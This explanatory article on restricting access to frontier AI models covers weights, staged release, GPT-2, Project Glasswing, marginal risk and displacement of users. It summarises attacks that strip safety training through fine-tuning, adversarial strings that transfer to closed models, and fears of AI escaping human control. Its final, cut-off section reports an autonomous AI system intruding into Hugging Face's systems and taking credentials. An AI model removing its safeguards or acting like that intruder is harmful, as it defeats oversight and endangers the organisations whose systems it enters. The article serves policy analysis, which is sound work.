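# Restricting the sharing of frontier AI models: what it can prevent and why it fails

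## What it means to restrict the sharing of an AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. The skills that let them write software or explain biology could also help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, so developers, and more recently governments, have sometimes limited who can use a model and in what form. A sharing restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who may download a model's weights or use the model through a service.

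### Weights and copies

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753.3 billion weights, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. At one or two bytes each, they take up roughly 0.75 to 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

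The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file takes only storage and bandwidth. On 2 September 2026, noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models, and the *GLM-5.3* page there later showed 442,064. Some of those downloads are surely repeats, but nobody could now track down every copy.

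Running a copy of a very large model still takes powerful hardware and some expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that the misuse risk from the largest published models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But it adds that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

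An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training data and code. The alternative is a hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls or supervises. Users send requests and get answers but never receive the weights.

### From internal use to public download

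Several arrangements lie between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places them on six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale with seven. The table merges these levels into five.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Monitor, change or shut down the model at will | Google's Flamingo |
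| Limited release | Chosen users get access, usually to a hosted model | If hosted: monitor, update safeguards, cut off any user | GLM-5.3 in its first two weeks |
| Public hosted service | Anyone who accepts the terms can send requests | Monitor, update safeguards for everyone at once, close accounts | Claude 4 |
| Hosted service with fine-tuning | Customers also train their own variant on the developer's servers | All of the above, and refuse or delete variants | GPT-5 |
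| Downloadable weights | A full copy | Publish a newer version or ask websites to remove the old one | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |

Controls matter even at the first level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

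A developer can limit a model's release in two ways. It can host the model and let chosen users send requests to it, which allows it to cut off any user at any time. Or it can give chosen users the weights under an agreement and rely on them to honor it. Solaiman judged gated downloads unreliable because a recipient can send the files to someone else, but still considered the gate a useful barrier. Weights can also leak when a staged release begins with hosted access. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

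A developer that offers a model as a public hosted service no longer chooses who uses it, but keeps most of its other controls. It can log requests, filter them, limit their rate and fix a flaw for all users at once. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to a paper by Shevlane. Structured access does not stop all misuse, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the success rate of attacks on safeguards as falling but still relatively high. However, the developer has a chance to notice an attack and respond to it.

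Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, blurs the distinction between hosted and open models because some hosted services sell it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 attack that used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's service. The paper concludes that restricting open weights prevents one way of tampering with models like this but does not fix the underlying weakness. That seems right, but a developer has more control over fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can screen the training examples, refuse the job or withdraw the fine-tuned model.

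A developer loses those options once the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats public release as the critical boundary on the whole range. Tse and colleagues note that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release of an open one.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. The first is broader access. Anyone can get the weights, and a developer that tries to limit them to certain users will find the limit hard to enforce, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. The second is customizability. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or train away its refusals. Hosted fine-tuning allows some of this, but it costs more and the developer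 sets the limits. Developers have so far had little success building safeguards that survive such changes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, training on a few dozen examples can undo current safeguards in minutes.

The third property is local use. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, which is one reason many people want open weights. Fourth, the developer cannot rescind access. It can take down the download page, but existing copies survive, and users pass them on through file-sharing networks. Taking the page down still has some effect. The UK AI Security Institute thinks it can slow the spread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a significant barrier for casual malicious users. Finally, the developer cannot by default monitor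 use, because people may run the model on their own computers, on rented cloud servers or through a specialised hosting company. Specialised hosts are a partial exception, according to Kapoor and colleagues, because they know which models their customers run and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

### Who imposes the restriction

Most restrictions so far have been companies' own decisions. Many large developers publish frameworks that tie access to capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a version of Meta's framework under which Meta does not release models rated "high" risk. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

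Z.ai placed milder restrictions on GLM-5.3. At first, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights after about two weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the more permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a wholly detached observer.

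A company can also restrict a model by attaching a licence to its published weights, but this restriction is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it.

A second kind of restriction rests on a voluntary agreement with governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though nothing compels them to keep these commitments. The published frameworks are largely a result of that agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

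Export controls legally require a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or, in some cases, to a foreign person. In June 2026 the US government abruptly ordered top US models suspended overseas, as Chang reported in the South China Morning Post.

The last kind is a statute written specifically for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act or California's SB 53. So far, these laws mostly require developers to document their models, disclose how they manage risk and report serious incidents. Zhang found that, for weapons and hacking risks, governments had largely enforced disclosure rather than prescribing particular technical measures. The decision whether to hold a model back has therefore stayed mostly with the company that built it.

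### The staged release of GPT-2

The usual historical example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In Solaiman's timeline, developers mostly released their language models openly until then and limited access more often afterwards.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it published the model in four sizes over nine months. It released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI wanted to study each version before releasing a larger one, and to give others time to adapt. Four outside research institutions worked with OpenAI on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written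 text. They had access to the larger models through a legal agreement, a secure interface or both.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported mixed findings from outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, so the last increase in size added little credibility. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

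Meanwhile, students at two universities had independently rebuilt GPT-2. One student decided not to publish, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI finished its release schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case.

OpenAI's view of the episode has changed. In August 2019 it expected staged release, combined with sharing among research partners, to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It later reviewed its experience with hosted models and found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an earlier expectation that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump.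 OpenAI now prefers iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them, though it says it may still limit some future models to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 study who had since left OpenAI, rejected this account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned. The 2019 study supports him on this point, because its stated reasons for the delay, misuse and the need for time to analyse risk, do not depend on a sudden jump. It is harder to say whether the caution was necessary, since nine months without visible misuse might mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2, which often produced gibberish, was not worth misusing.

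### What a restriction needs in order to work

Solaiman and colleagues had most of the difficulties that have come up in later restrictions. They found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication. They saw that each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. They also could not find out how far other groups had got with their own versions, although the effect of OpenAI's decision depended on what those groups did.

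For a restriction to prevent harm, four things have to go right:

1. Someone recognises the danger in time, before the model is widely available.
2. The model stays where its developer put it, so that permitted users do not pass on their access and thieves do not copy the weights.
3. Nobody else supplies an equivalent model.
4. Whoever makes the rule can enforce it against the people it is supposed to stop.

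The third condition is a matter of degree, because a restriction that competitors overtake after a year still leaves a year to repair vulnerable software. Even so, if each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. Real conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a longer restriction gives both thieves and competitors more time.

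## The case for restricting access to the most capable models

People who want to restrict the most capable models make two arguments, which they often conflate. The containment argument is that nobody can take back published weights, so developers should not publish a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, at least until the world can cope with it. The delay argument is that a restriction is worth having even though other developers will soon build equally capable models, because it gives defenders some time to prepare.

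The difference matters once a competitor catches up. Containment has then failed, whereas a delay may already have done its work.

### Publication cannot be undone

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) shaped much of the current argument for containment in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected some models in the near future to be capable enough to help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they pointed out that publishing a model cannot be undone. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

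A developer that holds back a model can still publish it later. This favours waiting when there is real doubt about publishing, provided that the developer learns something in the meantime and nobody else publishes an equivalent.

Irreversibility alone is a weak reason to restrict a model, because publishing a harmless model is irreversible too. The case for restriction also depends on attackers gaining more from publication than defenders do, and experience with ordinary software suggests the opposite. Seger and colleagues address this with questions taken from Shevlane and Dafoe. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. For software flaws, the answers favour publication, because attackers can often find the flaws unaided and a patch usually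 solves the whole problem. The answers are much less favourable for flaws in AI models, because researchers take a long time to find them, the fixes tend to be partial, and people who have built on an old copy may never update it.

Misusing a model is also much cheaper than developing one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train and 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt. An attacker who needs only one critical flaw in a power company's software might find it without many prompts.

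Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called this the proliferation problem and compared it with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a product usually keep it secret until the manufacturer has had time to release a patch. The paper suggests that developers might similarly avoid open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities until they can show that deployment is safe. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which sell access to hosted models and would gain commercially from such a rule. The argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to check it carefully.

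An embargo on a software flaw ends when the patch is ready, but it is not obvious what would count as a patch for a model that can help someone design a pathogen. Seger and colleagues wrote that some models would be too risky to open-source "at least initially", and that they might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient. Building that resilience could take a year or several decades.

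Some advocates of containment also worry that AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, examined five plans for stopping dangerous AI development. They concluded that most of these plans need limits on open release, because proliferation could make the models impossible to control. If thousands of people already hold copies of a dangerous model, a government that decides to halt it cannot shut it down from any single place. A delay of a few months would therefore do little to reassure people who take this risk seriously.

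*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a current statement of the containment argument, proposes a way to keep the benefits of openness for weaker models. Models meant for teaching would have open weights. Models used in research would require registration and monitoring, with stricter rules for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, with identity checks and records of use. Regulators or an independent standards body would define the access levels so that developers did not judge their own products.

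The proposal can be stated formally as a limit on X, the breadth of access to a system, which runs from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). X may not exceed a ceiling B, which falls as the system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential in its field of use, and rises as the developer demonstrates its safety. Four criteria covering these features each assign a level of restriction, and the strictest applies. The paper gives no values for B, so a regulator could not use the formula to set an actual limit. The formula does show that open-weight release sets X to 1 however dangerous the model is.

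The paper also concedes that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. It predicts that tiered access will make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but will not end it. This makes the containment argument look much like the delay argument.

### Safeguards that further training can remove

There is strong evidence that training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not make it safe to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites several teams that removed or weakened such training. Qi and colleagues needed only a few adversarial examples, and found that even harmless training data could weaken the safeguards. Another team undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples can be enough to remove or weaken current safeguards too.

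Testing a model with its safeguards in place therefore reveals little about what people will be able to do with the published weights, and no one is required to test a modified copy before uploading it. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess in advance how others might modify a model, which amounts to judging it by its capabilities, regardless of how it behaves with safeguards in place.

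A model that resisted harmful fine-tuning would considerably weaken the argument for containment. But Barnett and colleagues, rating the technologies their plans relied on, put such models in the lowest category of readiness, for ideas without even a working prototype.

Publishing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of others. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open-weight models to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

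Defenders of open weights can fairly answer part of this argument by pointing out that hosted models have had the same weakness. Besides the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a separate team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove protections from GPT-4. A developer that sells fine-tuning can't claim its model is safe just because the weights are on its own servers.

A developer has more control over fine-tuning on its own service than over fine-tuning of a downloaded copy. Screening a customer's training examples will miss some attacks, because harmless-looking data can also weaken safeguards, so the developer should also test the fine-tuned model. If the customer then misuses it, the developer can close the account and change the service to stop other customers from using the same method. When someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy, the original developer can do none of this and probably never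 hears about it.

So the case for hosting depends on developers doing these things. A company that sold fine-tuning without checking anything would lose much of the advantage.

### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named the delay argument's central idea but rejects containment as a long-term strategy. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees with them about the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would be ineffective and oppressive.

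Toner reasons that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so the number of people who can develop a model that helps novices engineer smallpox, for example, will grow. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

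Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For computer security, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, and getting the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as a sketch.

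There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the wide availability of a capability, and Toner supports some restriction for this purpose. She values the existing pattern in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents arrive months or years later. The other is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can start before anyone has built the model. A government could try to do this without restricting anyone.

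Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had set out a similar idea in more detail in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used harmfully, causing a first harm and then wider damage. Access restrictions act on the early part of this chain, and adaptation acts on the rest. For example, a company with no control over an AI model can still defend against deceptive emails written with it by making staff addresses harder to find, training staff to recognise the emails, and limiting how much any one stolen password unlocks.

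Bernardi and colleagues recommended staged release because it gives society more time for such work. They also argued that defenders could use the best models to find and fix flaws before models that could help attackers exploit them became widely available. They did not expect this to happen automatically. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and few people expect AI developers to delay release for that long.

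### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic put the delay argument into practice on a large scale. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

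Anthropic restricted access to the model because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would take less care. It wanted the people responsible for important software to find the flaws first. It also needed time to work on safeguards, because by its own account no company had yet built any strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At that time it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the participants into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

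According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement.

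Firefox is the best example of finding and fixing vulnerabilities together. Mozilla, which makes the browser, was already working with Anthropic, though it was not a named launch partner. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's developers had more practice by the time they used the newer model, which probably accounts for a little of the difference, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

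The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. The model increased the number that people could find in a few weeks, but developers still had to fix them all. According to pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, the Firefox release took roughly two months of work by more than 100 developers.

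Few open-source projects have 100 developers. The same author, pancake, maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs, largely alone and as a hobby. In October, pancake asked Anthropic to scan it and two weeks later received 372 reports at once, at one in the morning. The reports were well written, and pancake spotted no false positives. The project's policy is to disclose and fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

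The overall figures for open-source software show the same difficulty. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, but gives no count of how many the partners had fixed. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to scan their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

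Anthropic (2026) also runs a public dashboard of its open-source reports. By 2 November, seven months after the launch, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and more than half had gone to maintainers without an outside check.

Critics think the results are weaker than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals, and only 15 new ones since September. Over about the same period, the dashboard total rose from 421 to 629. The security researcher Patrick Garrity pointed out the mismatch in September, and the reason for it is still unclear. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also compared severity ratings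 for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the headline numbers of serious flaws are probably too high.

However, the public record leaves out a large part of the project. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco repairs its own products, the fix does not appear on Anthropic's dashboard. Large companies with paid security teams can presumably patch faster than volunteers, so 12% probably understates what the project achieved overall, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

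### What a few months are worth

A rough calculation with assumed numbers shows how much a lead might help. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, they will have fixed a share of 1 − 0.5^(t/3) after t months. A 4-month lead over attackers would then let them fix about 60% of the flaws, and a 6.5-month lead about 78%. The table adds a longer lead and two slower repair rates.

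| Assumed time to fix half the remaining flaws | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 6.5 months | Fixed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| 6 months | 37% | 53% | 75% |
| 12 months | 21% | 31% | 50% |

The extra two and a half months help fast defenders a lot. But defenders who need six months to fix half the flaws will have fixed fewer after 6.5 months than fast defenders fix in four. Paying people to review and write patches could therefore help as much as a stricter rule on access. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

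The case for delay depends above all on defenders using the time. They can't start until they have access to the model or its findings, and Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such advanced tools. Users must also install the patches once they are released. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how many users have done so, and attackers can keep exploiting the old version on any machine that hasn't been updated.

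The percentages also make partial progress look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has ten serious flaws, and each has an independent 78% chance of being repaired before attackers get a similar model, the chance that all ten are repaired in time is only about 8%. Repairing most of them still helps, because attackers have to search harder and many attacks depend on using several flaws together.

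The benefit of restricting access also depends on whether defenders can eventually find every flaw. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the flaws "finite" and thought defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web. If Holley is right, a few months of concentrated repair could have a lasting benefit. Experience so far is mixed. Pancake had fixed everything that an earlier OpenAI security tool found in radare2, but Mythos then found hundreds more flaws. If each new model finds more, defenders will need a new head start every time.

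The lead can also be shorter than the developer planned, as when unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short for the necessary changes, especially if several dangerous capabilities arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

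Delay probably helps most with software, because a developer can send a finished patch to millions of machines within days. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment, take years to build up, so a lead of four or six months would not change much. For dangers of that kind, someone who wants to restrict access has to rely mainly on containment, even though it requires the restriction to hold for far longer.

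## The case that restriction fails or does harm

Someone can oppose restriction without believing that open-weight models are safe. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw. Opponents doubt that a restriction reduces the danger enough to justify its drawbacks. It might withhold something people can already get, drive them to tools nobody monitors, or leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. It also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before anyone outside the company has used it.

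### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the extra danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a model only repeats what a web search would turn up, keeping it private prevents nothing. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step test on this idea in 2024. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time, because the answers can differ widely. The table is based on the two examples in their paper.

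| Step | Finding software flaws to exploit | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with which resources | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state automates the search for flaws | People target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, and a single good flaw is enough | Photo editing and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images of women |
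| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, scanning by defenders, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates the removals |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers automating the search with open models | Open models fine-tuned to depict specific people had already caused harm |
| 5. Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone |
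| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them | Misuse may move to small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so the marginal-risk test does not always favour openness. But a considerable marginal risk does not make a restriction useful. Image models had already spread too far to be contained, and the paper recommends acting against specialised versions and the images themselves.

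They also applied the test to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete, including the one by Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks. An incomplete analysis can still be right, but those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger. For example, researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet.

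This was a strong argument against restricting the models of early 2024, but it has weakened since. The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it did not expect defenders to stay ahead without help.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives tentative estimates for nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time, and significantly higher again when the researchers assumed an AI system that could reliably do every task in their benchmarks. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The estimates also cover what AI adds to attacks, which is broader than what publishing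 the weights adds. Even so, they are a reason not to treat the 2024 rating as a description of current models.

Another problem is that developers often compare a new model with models that are already available, so the baseline shifts with each release. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but 20 releases multiply the risk by about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, though it adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

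The problem is worst for open weights, which nobody can recall if the accumulated risk turns out to be too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release only against earlier ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Tse and colleagues accept that small increases add up, and advise developers to check periodically whether the trend justifies a different threshold. This advice comes partly from Z.ai, which publishes its weights.

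Competition makes the baseline even less reliable. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. One careless release could then lower the standard for other companies. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* gives an example in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total increase of 10%. If they continued at that rate for a year, the risk would more than triple.

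Much of the disagreement depends on who is making the decision. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. The first to publish adds nearly all of the risk, and each of the other four can then truthfully say that its own release adds almost none. A company deciding alone is right to consider only the risk its own release adds, since keeping its model private would prevent almost no harm. A government that could bind all five should instead compare the risk if they all publish with the risk if none do. Low marginal risk is therefore a good objection to restricting one developer while its competitors continue to publish, but a much weaker objection to an enforceable rule that covers everyone.

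Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their test as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and cannot cover risks nobody has thought of yet. The second gap matters most for a model that can do something no earlier model could.

### Where users go instead

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restriction can make AI less safe. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, Gomes predicts that if access is limited and people have no supervised alternative, some will use AI through informal channels, countries without their own infrastructure will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. This would hide activity that someone could otherwise have audited.

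Gomes has no direct measurement of this effect for AI models and argues mostly from related cases. One is US export controls on advanced chips. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Another is workplace restrictions on software. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no provider can monitor their use.

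The chip case shows that some buyers will break the law to get restricted chips. But smugglers need a supply of chips, and there is no equivalent supply of a model whose weights have never left the developer's servers. One prosecution is also weak evidence of how well the controls worked overall, because a rule that some people evade at high cost may still stop many others. In one respect, though, models are harder to restrict than chips, because anyone can copy leaked weights, while a smuggled chip serves only one buyer at a time.

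The Gartner figure carries over less well, because the employees could easily reach the prohibited public tools with a browser. Their behaviour cannot show what people do when no comparable model is available. The figure also includes suspected use, and office workers who want to save time are a poor guide to how criminals behave. The local programs are direct evidence about models, but they prove only that unmonitored use is possible, which would remain true whatever a government did about next year's best model.

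Restricting a frontier model will mostly push users to open-weight models if those can do the same work. When open models are well behind, users who need the best model have no substitute, and the rest may not have needed it anyway.

Some more direct evidence comes from the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which a group of US senators criticised the administration's handling of access to American models. They wrote in August that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was increasing the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models. This claim about incentives would be more convincing with figures on how many customers had switched. The senators also objected more to unpredictability than to restriction, since they insisted that the government could not be passive about dangerous capabilities. A company that cannot tell whether its supplier's model will be available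 next month has a reason to switch even when the current rules are mild.

Gomes does not conclude that governments should leave open weights alone. Restricting them while subsidising access to monitored cloud services would keep more activity where someone can audit it, though Gomes expects people determined to avoid oversight to leave regardless. Gomes prefers publishing weights widely and building verification into the chips that run them, for example by having the chips keep signed records of large training runs. Full verification requires new chips, and the old ones would keep working for years without it, so this approach cannot replace access rules in the near future.

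Restrictions are aimed mainly at people determined to avoid oversight. If an attacker moves from a strong hosted model to a weaker open one, there is one less chance to catch them, but they also have a worse tool. Which matters more depends on how good the hosted provider's monitoring was and how much weaker the open model is. A restriction achieves very little when it drives honest users, such as a hospital or a small software company, to an unmonitored model.

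### When safeguards refuse the defender

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems, an autonomous AI system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. It had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the models and datasets on the public site. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened.

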